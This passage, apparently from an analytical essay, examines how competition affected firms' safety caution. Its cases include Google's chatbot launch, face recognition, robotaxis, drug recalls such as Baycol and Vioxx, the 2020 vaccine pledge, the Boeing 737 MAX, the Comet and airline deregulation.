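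Google's fear of losing search income is also hard to separate from its fear for its reputation, because the income depends on people trusting its answers. The Wall Street Journal's sources said executives worried about both. Gebru's explanation is that Google had too little to gain from a chatbot to risk its reputation until ChatGPT threatened its core business. Mollman (2023), in *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*, reported that in March 2023 the head of Bard was still telling staff that the product was "not search".

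Google's search business has so far survived the arrival of chatbots, though executives in 2021 could not have known that it would. Fortune (2025) put search at 56% of Alphabet's annual revenue, and search revenue grew 11% in the first half of 2025. It grew 12% year on year in the third quarter of 2026, to $63.35 billion, and Pichai credited AI with raising the number of searches. Competition from AI also helped Google in court. In September 2025, a judge who had found that Google held an illegal monopoly in search declined to break it up, writing that generative AI had "changed the course of this case", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025).

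Of the three explanations for abandoned caution (pressure, learning and convenience), pressure fits Google best. Its reviewers still judged the chatbot unready in March 2023, while its managers lowered the passing score and shortened the reviews. Google also learned from ChatGPT, but mostly about demand and the public's patience. In the running example, that kind of learning leads a firm to accept more risk. Convenience probably explains part of Google's earlier delay. Google still showed some restraint, giving Bard to testers for six weeks before any of the public could use it.

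### Face recognition: a standard that moved slowly

In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said the company had built face-recognition technology and withheld it. He worried about combining it with mobile phone tracking. Such a tool can identify a stranger from a photograph, which could help a stalker or a police state as easily as someone who has forgotten an acquaintance's name.

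Clearview AI, a small American entrant founded in 2017, ignored this concern. The New York Times revealed in January 2020 that Clearview had copied more than three billion photographs from social networks and other websites and was selling face searches to the police. Clearview said more than 600 law-enforcement agencies had started using its service within the previous year. PimEyes, a website that began in Poland, sold a similar search to anyone who uploaded a picture.

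Clearview's launch showed demand from police forces, but the criticism it drew did not make it easier for other firms to follow. Google and Facebook told Clearview to stop copying images from their sites. Data-protection authorities in Italy, France and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed not to sell its database to most private companies in the United States.

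The incumbents became more cautious in these years. IBM left the general face-recognition business in June 2020, and Amazon suspended police use of its software, both during protests against police violence. In November 2021 Facebook shut down its system for recognising people in users' photographs and deleted the face data of more than a billion people. It had recently settled a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law for $650 million. Clearview had already created the risk, but it had also shown that a large company that followed it would face real legal bills. Face search also did not take customers from Google's main business, so Google had little to lose by leaving the market to others.

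Smart glasses have made that restraint harder to maintain. In 2024 two Harvard students connected Meta's camera glasses to PimEyes and identified strangers on the street. In June 2026 WIRED found that Meta had built a face-recognition system called NameTag into the phone app for its Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses. Horne (2026), in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*, reported that Meta had not switched the feature on, though it had added core parts as early as January.

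*Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that more than fifty million phones had Meta's smart glasses app, which contained a dormant face recognition system. The system could turn a face into a numerical signature and compare it with profiles stored on the phone, without telling the person in view. Andy Stone, a Meta vice-president, called the work "purely exploratory" and said the company had made no final decision. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta also said the software "does not exist". The company deleted the code the day after WIRED's article, following an outcry led by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

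The three readings fit Meta badly, because no large competitor had launched face-recognising glasses before Meta built its own. Meta also had not learned that the technology was harmless, and it had no older product that the technology threatened. It seems to have prepared the glasses so that it could launch them quickly if the public would accept them or a rival moved first. Only the reaction it expects restrains a company in that position. Deleting the code satisfied the critics, but Meta can put it back in an ordinary update.

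### Robotaxis: caution that survived

Google began work on driverless cars in 2009 and made the project a separate Alphabet company, Waymo, in 2016. Waymo usually offered driverless rides to its employees first, then to invited passengers, and then to the public, one area at a time. It opened a fully driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020.

General Motors' Cruise moved faster. It charged passengers for driverless rides in San Francisco from 2022, and in 2023 it repeatedly announced plans to expand to new cities. In August 2023 California's utilities regulator allowed both companies to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles told Cruise to halve its fleet there.

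On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented what they could do. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

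Waymo kept its permits and grew. It provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 250,000 in April 2025. When it raised $16 billion in February 2026, it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas. Despite its caution, some of its cars drove past stopped school buses, and it recalled its software in December 2025.

Tesla entered in June 2025 with a small paid service in Austin, Texas, for invited passengers. It put an employee in the front passenger seat of each car, and in January 2026 it began giving some rides without one. Waymo opened motorway trips to the public in November 2025, but its employees had been taking them without a driver since early 2024. That long trial suggests Waymo was acting on what it had learned more than on competitive pressure, though Tesla may have influenced the final date. Waymo also grew fastest after Cruise had left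 the road, when it faced less competition. Its parent company, Alphabet, had no taxi business to protect from robotaxis.

The accident is one reason the robotaxi industry took a different course. A car crash has a victim, a place and a time, and American law requires companies to report crashes involving driverless cars to the federal safety regulator. A chatbot's bad advice usually reaches one person in private, and people may never connect it to an injury.

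Robotaxi companies also needed permits, so California could punish Cruise without punishing Waymo. Cruise bore most of the consequences of its accident, and Waymo, which had been more careful, gained its customers. The regulator also judged each company's cars separately, so Waymo would have gained nothing by arguing that Cruise was already taking the same risk. Chatbots needed no such permit in 2022.

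Alphabet's wealth helped too. General Motors gave up on Cruise after spending over $10 billion in about eight years, while Alphabet made $40.58 billion in operating income in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But wealth cannot be the whole explanation, because Alphabet also owned Google, which rushed out a chatbot in 2023. OpenAI threatened the business that funded the rest of Alphabet, while Waymo's rivals threatened one that Alphabet hoped to have one day.

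## Drug makers: competition when a regulator controls the launch

Drug makers face stricter permit rules than those that restrained the robotaxi companies. No company may sell a new medicine in the United States until the FDA has accepted its evidence that the drug is safe and effective. A firm that fears a rival therefore cannot respond by launching an untested drug.

In the running example, two firms competing for an 80% share without a regulator launch at year 4.0, with a 15% chance of disaster. If a regulator blocks every launch until that chance has fallen to 5%, they must wait until year 7.7. If one firm then gets approval just ahead of the other, the leader is worth 27.8 and the follower 9.3, or 37.1 together. Without the regulator, the two firms are worth 26.8 together, while a lone firm is worth 37.5.

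Even with the approval gate, leading is still worth 18.5 more than following, so a firm has reason to spend up to that amount on getting ahead by other means. Competition shifts to areas the regulator monitors poorly, such as the dose, the choice of patients for the trials, what sales staff tell doctors, and how quickly the firm reports harm.

### What approval cannot show

*Potential for Conflict of Interest*, a 2004 study by Psaty, Furberg and colleagues of a Bayer statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug), described how trials before approval can miss harms. When the FDA approved each statin, its maker had several thousand patient-years of experience with it, one patient-year being one patient taking the drug for a year. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000 each year, there is a 61% chance that no case appears in 5,000 patient-years. Short trials also cannot reveal harm that takes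 years to develop, and they may include few people who take other medicines. Of the 548 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1975 and 1999, 56 later received a prominent safety warning or left the market.

Oversight weakens after approval. The maker collects reports of harm, judges whether its drug was to blame and recommends any new study or change to the label. Companies often promised further trials as a condition of approval, but by 2003 more than half of those trials had not begun. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews, but while Bayer's statin was on sale, the law barred the agency from spending those fees on monitoring approved drugs.

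### Baycol: a late statin at a higher dose

When Bayer launched cerivastatin in the United States in February 1998 under the name Baycol, five other statins were already on the market. At 0.3 mg, the highest dose the FDA had approved, it lowered harmful cholesterol by about 28%, roughly as much as the lowest dose of its rival atorvastatin (Lipitor), whose highest dose lowered it by up to 60%. According to INSEAD's *Baycol/Lipobay* (2006), a business-school case study, Bayer priced the drug aggressively, but sales picked up only when it offered higher doses.

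In rare cases, statins cause rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that may lead to kidney failure and death. Psaty and colleagues used exhibits from a Texas lawsuit to compare what Bayer knew about this risk with what it did in public.

| Date | Inside Bayer | In public |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 1998 | Five of the first six American patients with rhabdomyolysis also took gemfibrozil, another cholesterol drug | The label warns of rhabdomyolysis and advises against such combinations in general |
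| July–September 1999 | In a trial of 1.6 mg, about 12% of patients show signs of severe muscle damage, and a committee decides not to publish | Bayer applies to sell a 0.8 mg dose |
| December 1999 | Staff estimate that Baycol alone carries about ten times the risk of other statins | The label forbids use with gemfibrozil |
| March 2000 | Company scientists conclude that Baycol alone "substantially elevates risk" | No announcement |
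| July 2000 | | The FDA approves 0.8 mg |
| April 2001 | Bayer's own study finds that gemfibrozil raises the amount of Baycol in the blood two- to sevenfold | The label tells doctors to start patients at 0.4 mg |
| August 2001 | | Bayer withdraws the drug |

If 1.5% of Baycol patients took gemfibrozil, as Bayer's figures suggested, the probability of finding it in five of the first six cases by chance was about one in 220 million. A three-day study could have tested the suspicion within weeks, but Bayer took almost three years to confirm it. Independent researchers later ran such a study on ten people and found that gemfibrozil made a 0.3 mg dose of Baycol act like about 1.7 mg, more than twice the highest dose the FDA ever approved.

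FDA scientists counted 31 American deaths from rhabdomyolysis among people taking Baycol, or 3.16 per million prescriptions, compared with 0.09 for the other statins together. *Data Mining of the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System and Animal Experiments* notes that 12 of the 31 had also taken gemfibrozil, so Baycol was dangerous on its own too. The FDA linked at least 52 deaths worldwide to Baycol, according to News On 6's *$100 million lawsuit questions Bayer's handling of recalled cholesterol drug* (2003), and later press reports put the number around 100.

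Documents show that Bayer wanted the higher dose, 0.8 mg, to match the effectiveness of rival statins, and an internal letter from June 1999 included an estimate that it would add $25 million a month to sales. Bayer applied for approval seven weeks after the committee decided not to publish the 1.6 mg trial, in which company scientists saw side effects rise exponentially above 0.8 mg. The FDA's reviewer noticed that 0.8 mg caused more signs of muscle damage in small, older women, but the agency approved the dose anyway.

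Competition may also have slowed the warnings, but this is an inference. Psaty and colleagues blame a conflict of interest that affects any company judging its own product, including the emotional investment of the people who developed it. A drug maker with no rivals would have the same conflict. But rivals probably made it worse for Bayer, because a worried doctor could switch a patient to another statin the same day. Because those alternatives existed, patients would have lost little if Bayer had stopped sales in 2000.

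The evidence comes largely from Bayer's opponents. Plaintiffs' lawyers had paid all of the 2004 study's four authors as expert witnesses, and trial exhibits are only a selection of the documents. Bayer told reporters that the lawyers had taken its e-mails out of context. Pharmafile's *Bayer denies Lipobay cover-up* (2003) quotes a company statement that it had acted "responsibly, promptly and appropriately". The Texas jury found for Bayer in March 2003, but by September 2004 the company had agreed to settle 2,861 lawsuits. In 2007, under the Dallas County District Court's *Final Judgment and Agreed Permanent Injunction*, it agreed to pay $8 million to thirty states and to register its clinical trials publicly, without admitting that it had failed to warn anyone.

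Baycol's withdrawal made at least one competitor more careful about dose. AstraZeneca was preparing its own statin, Crestor. After regulators began to look harder at all statins, it dropped the 80 mg version and launched several months late. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Don't ride the Crestor wave, says Lancet* (2003) reports that the medical journal then accused the company of pushing "its marketing machine too hard and too fast". AstraZeneca called the editorial flawed. If the journal was right, competition was now affecting the sales campaign instead of the dose, which regulators were watching.

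### Vioxx: competing over what doctors hear

Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, won approval in May 1999, a few months after its closest rival, Celebrex. Both belonged to a new class, the coxibs, designed to relieve arthritis pain with less stomach damage than older drugs such as naproxen.

The trials behind the approval were poorly suited to finding heart problems. Fewer than 300 patients had taken 50 mg a day for more than six months, and no expert panel had checked which of the patients' illnesses involved the heart. *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* reports that the trials also included few patients with heart disease, but that 69% of older people on arthritis medicines in Western Australia in 2000 were also on medicines for heart and circulatory disease. Nothing in these records shows that Merck designed the trials with Celebrex in mind, and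 drug makers commonly leave sicker patients out of trials.

In March 2000 Merck announced the results of VIGOR, an 8,076-patient trial meant to show that Vioxx was gentler on the stomach than naproxen. Patients on Vioxx had roughly half as many serious stomach and bowel problems, but about 0.5% of them had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen. The trial had no placebo group, so the gap could mean either that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them, and Merck chose the second explanation.

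Waxman (2005), in *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians*, used more than 20,000 pages of Merck documents to reconstruct what the company did next. Waxman was the senior Democrat on the congressional committee that had requested the documents. On 1 May 2000 Merck sent its sales force a bulletin on how to answer a competitor's argument that Vioxx caused more heart attacks than Celebrex. Representatives were to show doctors a "Cardiovascular Card" that presented patients on Vioxx as eight times less likely to die of heart attacks and strokes than patients on older painkillers. The card's figures came from the small trials done before approval and left out the VIGOR trial. An FDA reviewer later told Waxman's staff that the figures' relevance to heart safety was "nonexistent".

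Merck also tied its sales representatives' pay to market share. In 2000 they could earn $2,000 for each of three targets, the highest a 61% share. That July, a memo to vice presidents urged the sales force to stop defending Vioxx against "outrageous claims from our competitors" and start selling its effectiveness. In February 2001, the day after an FDA advisory committee voted that doctors should hear about the heart findings, Merck told representatives not to raise the subject. By April 2001 Vioxx had 51.2% of the coxib market, a record that a Merck executive celebrated in a voice message to the sales force.

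The link between competition and the sales message is documented here. But competition can also expose a hazard that the maker would rather not discuss. Merck needed its card partly because a rival was telling doctors about the danger. The rival's candour had limits, however, because its own drug, Celebrex, belonged to the same class. According to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*, Pfizer, which later owned Celebrex, denied at an FDA hearing in 2005 that the drug caused heart attacks, despite holding unpublished evidence that it did.

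The FDA had less power over the label than over the launch, because it had to agree on new wording with the company. In October 2001 it proposed a warning that the heart attack risk in VIGOR had been five times higher on Vioxx. Merck resisted for about six months. The April 2002 label put the finding under "precautions" instead of "warnings" and called its significance "unknown", a word that sales representatives then used to reassure doctors. The income from Vioxx, whose sales reached $2.5 billion in 2003, was reason enough for Merck to resist, so any influence from competition with Celebrex is an inference.

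Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after a trial against a placebo found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. By then, four and a half years after VIGOR, doctors in the United States had written more than 100 million prescriptions, most of them after that first result.

Estimates of the harm differ widely. Waxman cites an estimate that as many as 88,000 to 140,000 Americans suffered heart attacks, strokes and other serious complications. Estimates of American deaths run from about 10,000 to between 40,000 and 60,000, the range given in *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* estimates 1.3 million extra cases worldwide by applying the rate from the placebo trial to 80 million users. That is probably too high, because the extra risk in the trial appeared after 18 months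 of treatment and many users took the drug for much less time.

Waxman's staff had no documents from Pfizer, so they could not say whether Merck behaved worse than its competitor. Heinley (2006), writing on Merck's behalf in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, rejected the criticism and said the company's marketing had been balanced and accurate. In 2011 Merck agreed to pay $950 million to settle criminal and civil claims (U.S. Department of Justice, *U.S. Pharmaceutical Company Merck Sharp & Dohme to Pay Nearly One Billion*). It pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour for promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. It also settled civil allegations that it had made misleading statements about the drug's heart safety.

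### Recalls of generic drugs

Two famous scandals cannot show whether competition makes drugs less safe in general, but generic drugs allow a broader test. Since 1984 a company has been able to copy an existing drug without repeating the large clinical trials, provided it shows that the copy acts in the body like the original. It must use the same active ingredient, so it competes mainly on price and saves money in manufacturing, where patients and doctors cannot see the difference.

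Ball, Shah and Wowak (2018), in *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry*, used the FDA's list of approved products to measure competition and compared it with firms' manufacturing recalls. Their data cover 939 recalls at 64 firms from 2002 to 2014, according to Roddel (2018), in *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry*. More competition was associated with more recalls for serious defects, which can cause death or reversible injury and which managers have little choice about recalling. It was also associated with fewer recalls for minor faults such as small labelling errors, where managers have more discretion.

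The drop in minor recalls suggests that managers under pressure also kept quiet when they could, which resembles the slow reporting in the Baycol case. Carelessness alone should have increased both kinds of recall. But the study finds only an association, and drugs with many makers differ from others. They may sell in larger volumes, for instance, which gives serious faults more chances to come to light. The researchers propose that the FDA require more detail about how a firm will make a generic drug and inspect its plants more strictly.

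A competitor's recall doesn't reliably restore caution. *Product Recalls and New Product Development* found that in a high-margin, highly competitive industry, a recall delayed a firm's own new products by up to 43 days, costing more than $10 million in revenue. But when competitors had more recalls than usual, listed companies and companies with a wide range of products finished their own new products more than two weeks sooner, apparently because they saw a chance to gain sales.

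### The vaccine pledge of September 2020

On 11 August 2020 Russia registered Sputnik V, a covid-19 vaccine, after tests on 76 volunteers. It had not run a phase 3 trial, the large final study that shows whether a vaccine works and how safe it is. In the United States, President Trump said that approval could come as early as October, before the November election. In a STAT and Harris poll, 78% of respondents worried that politics rather than science was driving vaccine approval.

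On 8 September the chief executives of nine companies promised not to seek approval or emergency authorisation until a phase 3 trial had demonstrated safety and efficacy. Dyer (2020) lists them as AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi. All nine kept the promise. Pfizer and BioNTech applied to the FDA on 20 November and Moderna on 30 November, both with phase 3 results. Merck abandoned its vaccines in January 2021 without applying.

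The small number of signatories helped. The nine included the companies behind the three vaccines furthest ahead, so each leader had a promise from the Western rivals most likely to beat it. Russian and Chinese makers had not signed, but they could not sell in the United States without the same FDA decision, so their haste did not threaten the signatories' place in that market. Applications for authorisation are also public, so everyone would have known about a breach at once.

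Keeping the promise also cost little. The leaders had been running phase 3 trials since the summer and expected results within months. At the running example's 10% discount rate, a two-month delay costs a firm about 1.7% of the value of its launch if its rivals wait too. The first-mover advantage was small, so the threat of preemption was weak. Even a firm that came second would do well, because the American government had already ordered 100 million doses from Pfizer and BioNTech for $1.95 billion and signed similar contracts with competitors, and no company could make enough vaccine for everyone.

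The companies also shared the danger of losing public trust. They said in a statement, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Science will come 1st in race for coronavirus vaccine*, that the pledge would help to "ensure public confidence" in the process. Distrust spreads between competitors, since a drug recall can change how doctors and patients see a whole category, as *Pharmaceutical Product Recalls* points out. GlaxoSmithKline, Merck, Pfizer and Sanofi sold many other vaccines that a scandal could have damaged. Moderna, BioNTech and Novavax signed too, though they had no approved product to protect. A shared danger can make firms hurry when nothing stops a rival from going first, but here the FDA controlled the launch.

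The FDA's demands were stricter than the pledge, which had set no length of follow-up. On 6 October, after objections from the White House, the agency published guidance asking for at least two months of follow-up on half or more of the trial's participants after their last dose. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, had said the company could know by the end of October whether the vaccine worked, but ten days after the guidance he announced that it would wait for the safety data until the third week of November. On 9 November Pfizer reported that the vaccine was more than 90% effective. It applied eleven days later, once it had the follow-up the FDA had asked for. By then covid-19 was killing more than a thousand Americans a day, so even a short wait harmed the public.

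The companies' promise overlapped heavily with the rules. According to Johnson & Johnson, it referred to a phase 3 study designed "to meet the requirements of expert regulatory authorities". If regulators insisted on phase 3 data, the companies had promised little more than to follow the rules.

The law, however, was looser than the regulators' practice. To grant an emergency authorisation, the FDA needs only reason to believe that a product "may be effective" and that its benefits outweigh its risks. It had granted one for the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine in March 2020 and withdrawn it in June. The FDA's vaccine guidance was not binding, and a president who wanted a vaccine before the election might have overruled it. The pledge guarded against this, because the FDA could hardly authorise a vaccine whose maker refused to apply. The pledge mattered most in the four weeks before the guidance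 appeared, but it was not tested, since no official is known to have asked a company to apply early.

The companies had promised restraint at the approval stage, where the regulator's control was already strongest. They did not promise to publish their trial data, and they kept the option of applying before a trial's scheduled end if early results were good. The promise also did not limit what a company could tell doctors after authorisation or how long it could take to act on reports of harm, the two matters in which Bayer and Merck had failed.

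## Aircraft makers and airlines: deadline pressure under certification

Aircraft makers, like drug makers, need a regulator's approval before they can sell. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each design and also oversees the airlines that fly it. A maker that fears a rival can still choose a design that is quicker to certify and make promises to customers before its engineers know how the aircraft will behave, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

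### How a rival's launch became a design rule

Airbus and Boeing make most of the world's large airliners. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. It competed with Boeing's 737, first certified in 1967. Much of what is known about Boeing's response comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after collecting some 600,000 pages of records.

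Boeing had been considering a completely new aircraft since 2005. In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran its airliner division, told employees he didn't think the company would put new engines on the 737. That spring the chief executive of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, reportedly called Boeing's chief executive to say that American was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. In July American ordered 260 Airbus aircraft, half of them A320neos, and pledged to buy 100 re-engined 737s that Boeing had not yet formally launched. Boeing launched the re-engined plane in August as the 737 MAX, with commitments from five airlines for 496 aircraft. One industry analyst put the cost of re-engining at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

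This case shows how competition with Airbus affected Boeing's caution during the five and a half years between launch and certification. It is not strictly an example of a firm ending voluntary restraint, because Boeing had not been holding back a dangerous product. Re-engining was not reckless in itself either, since Airbus had done the same.

Airlines order aircraft years before delivery, so the two makers were competing on promises. Boeing promised that pilots who already flew the previous 737 could switch to the MAX after a short computer course, without simulator training. This was worth a lot to airlines because simulators are scarce and pilots can't carry passengers while training in them. In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines that would cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200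 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

The MAX's chief project engineer later described avoiding simulator training as a "design objective". Boeing had therefore set a limit on pilot training before it knew what pilots would need to learn about the aircraft. In 2013 an engineer proposed adding synthetic airspeed, a computed estimate of speed that pilots can check against the sensors, as Boeing had done on its 787. Managers refused because of the cost and because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training.

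The schedule was also tight, and managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from retesting the aircraft's electronics to save money.

### A system that pilots did not know about

The MAX's engines were larger than the old ones and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in certain manoeuvres. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was too steep, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight, and do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

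The FAA lets some Boeing employees, known as authorised representatives, check the company's work on the agency's behalf. The committee's records show that little of what Boeing learned about MCAS reached the FAA.

| Date | Inside Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and calls the result "catastrophic" | Guidance assumes a response within four seconds, and Boeing has no record of sharing the test result |
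| June 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS as part of an older system, because a "new function" could mean more certification work and training | The committee found no evidence that Boeing's representative, who agreed to the plan, told the agency |
| March 2016 | Managers approve a more powerful MCAS that also works at low speed | Hours later, officials who do not know about the change let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
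| June 2016 | After a test flight, a representative raises the danger of false sensor readings | The representative does not pass on the concern |
| August 2017 | Boeing reports to its supplier that a warning meant to show when the two sensors disagree does not work on most MAX aircraft | A representative accepts a plan to fix it in 2020 and does not tell the agency |

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they perceived "undue pressure".

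The chief project engineer told the committee that when he approved the more powerful version, he did not know that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond. In January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the crisis at more than $18 billion. It had an enormous franchise value to protect, which should have made it cautious, but future profits can restrain a firm only if the people making the decision can see the danger. In the timing models, a firm under pressure knowingly accepts more risk, but Boeing's managers seem to have set targets that discouraged anyone from finding out how large the risk was.

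### The crashes of 2018 and 2019

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic fitted a replacement sensor that read 21 degrees wrong to a MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air. On the next flight MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, until an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the motor that moves the tail surface. The captain left this out of his log entry. The next day a different crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

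In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so, and kept it grounded until November 2020. This crash and the earlier one killed 346 people in total.

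Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor, the incomplete maintenance log and the crew's handling of the emergency. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that one investigator said the crash would not have happened if any of the nine had been absent. Ethiopia's investigators attributed the second crash to MCAS and the false reading that triggered it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed that MCAS was part of the cause but wanted the finding to also cover the crew's management of the event, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*. The NTSB also concluded that a bird had probably struck the sensor, and noted that Boeing had sent information about MCAS to every operator four months before the crash.

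### How much of this was competition?

After the Indonesian findings, Boeing (2019) called safety "an enduring value" and said that, with its software changes, MCAS would compare both sensors, activate only once in response to a false reading, and never push harder than the pilot could pull. Boeing and the FAA also suggested that the original certification had complied with the rules. A draft FAA review from February 2019 had found no violations, though it questioned the assumptions about how quickly pilots would react. The House committee responded that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the rules were inadequate.

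In January 2021 Boeing admitted to misleading the FAA and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion under a deal that deferred prosecution (Michigan Public, *Boeing To Pay $2.5 Billion Settlement Over Deadly 737 Max Crashes*, 2021). In 2022 a jury acquitted the only individual charged, a former chief technical pilot. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the criminal case against the company at the government's request, though he made clear that he disagreed (Wicho, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*, 2025). By August 2026 Boeing was accepting full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in open court (Finn, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026). A Chicago jury awarded the UN worker's family $29 million.

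The evidence that competition mattered is unusually direct. Airbus's launch led to the re-engined 737, the training promise helped to sell it, and employees wrote that they were playing down MCAS to avoid extra training. The link between competition and the design of MCAS is less clear. A safer MCAS needed no new sensor, because the aircraft already carried two, and the version on Boeing's KC-46 military tanker already compared sensor readings. Hardware costs therefore cannot explain the design. The training target might, since pilots would have had to learn about a system that shut itself off when the sensors disagreed, but no document in the committee's main findings gives that as the reason.

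The 787 is a useful comparison because Boeing launched it before Airbus had a direct competitor. Regulators grounded it in 2013 after two battery incidents. The NTSB found the same weaknesses that the committee later found in the MAX: poor FAA oversight, deficiencies that Boeing's representatives had missed, and flawed safety assumptions. The 787 was years behind schedule, so Boeing still faced deadline pressure, but no rival's launch had set the deadline.

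Competition explains why Boeing wanted to present MCAS as a minor change, but not why the FAA accepted that description or let the aircraft keep flying after its own forecast of 15 more crashes. The FAA could have blocked the launch, but it relied on Boeing to identify which parts of the aircraft were new enough to need close review.

### The Comet: a leader that paid for its followers' lesson

The British firm de Havilland put the first jet airliner, the Comet, into service in May 1952, when no competitor had a jet in service. The Boeing 707 followed more than six years later. The Comet flew much higher than propeller aircraft, so its cabin had to hold a much greater pressure, and each flight stretched and relaxed the metal.

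In January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing 35 people. The airline, BOAC, stopped flying Comets and modified them to guard against the most likely causes, such as an engine fire. It resumed flights ten weeks later without knowing why the plane had broken up. Sixteen days after that, another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people, and Britain withdrew the Comet's certificate.

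Government engineers then put a whole Comet in a tank of water and raised and lowered the cabin pressure to simulate repeated flights. The fuselage burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, from a fatigue crack that had started at the corner of a window. In de Havilland's own fatigue test, a section of cabin had lasted about 18,000 cycles. But the company had first tested that section's strength at a far higher pressure, which made the metal more resistant to fatigue. De Havilland had been careful by the standards of the time, testing beyond what the rules required, and still misjudged the hazard. More time without a rival might not have helped unless the company had also changed the test.

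De Havilland's competitors learned from a public inquiry why its Comet jets had broken up. Boeing and Douglas gave their own jets thicker skins and strips of metal that would stop a crack from spreading, and Boeing demonstrated this by driving blades into a pressurised fuselage. John Cunningham, de Havilland's chief test pilot, recalled American manufacturers admitting that the same thing would have happened to them. A redesigned Comet opened the first transatlantic jet service in October 1958, three weeks before Pan American's 707, but it came too late for de Havilland, which built little more than 100 Comets of all kinds, while Douglas built 556 DC-8s and Boeing sold over 800 civil 707s.

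Boeing's success against the Comet is the usual example of a second-mover advantage, but the American jets carried about twice as many passengers and would probably have taken most of the market anyway. Boeing did benefit from being late, but it had not been waiting to see how the Comet fared, since its prototype first flew only three months after the Naples crash.

### Airlines after deregulation

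Airline deregulation offers a broader test than any single aircraft. Until 1978 the US Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Congress then phased out those controls, new airlines entered, and fares fell. Competition increased sharply, but the FAA kept its power over safety.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found no rise in accident risk after 1978. With other conditions held constant, the accident rate fell by about 7% a year over the whole period, which halves it every ten years. In 1980–86 these airlines had about three accidents per million departures, counting any event that killed or seriously injured someone or substantially damaged the aircraft. Many people had expected more accidents, and the lawyer Paul Stephen Dempsey, quoted in McKenzie's *Making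 Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, wrote in 1990 that price competition had "had a deleterious effect upon carrier safety", but the accident figures support neither view.

An industry average can hide trouble at weaker firms, and competition might cause harm by squeezing their profits. Rose therefore compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) in the previous year, so that the cost of a crash could not itself produce the result. The analysis also controlled for flight length, experience, foreign routes and conditions in Alaska, where accident rates were about three and a half times as high.

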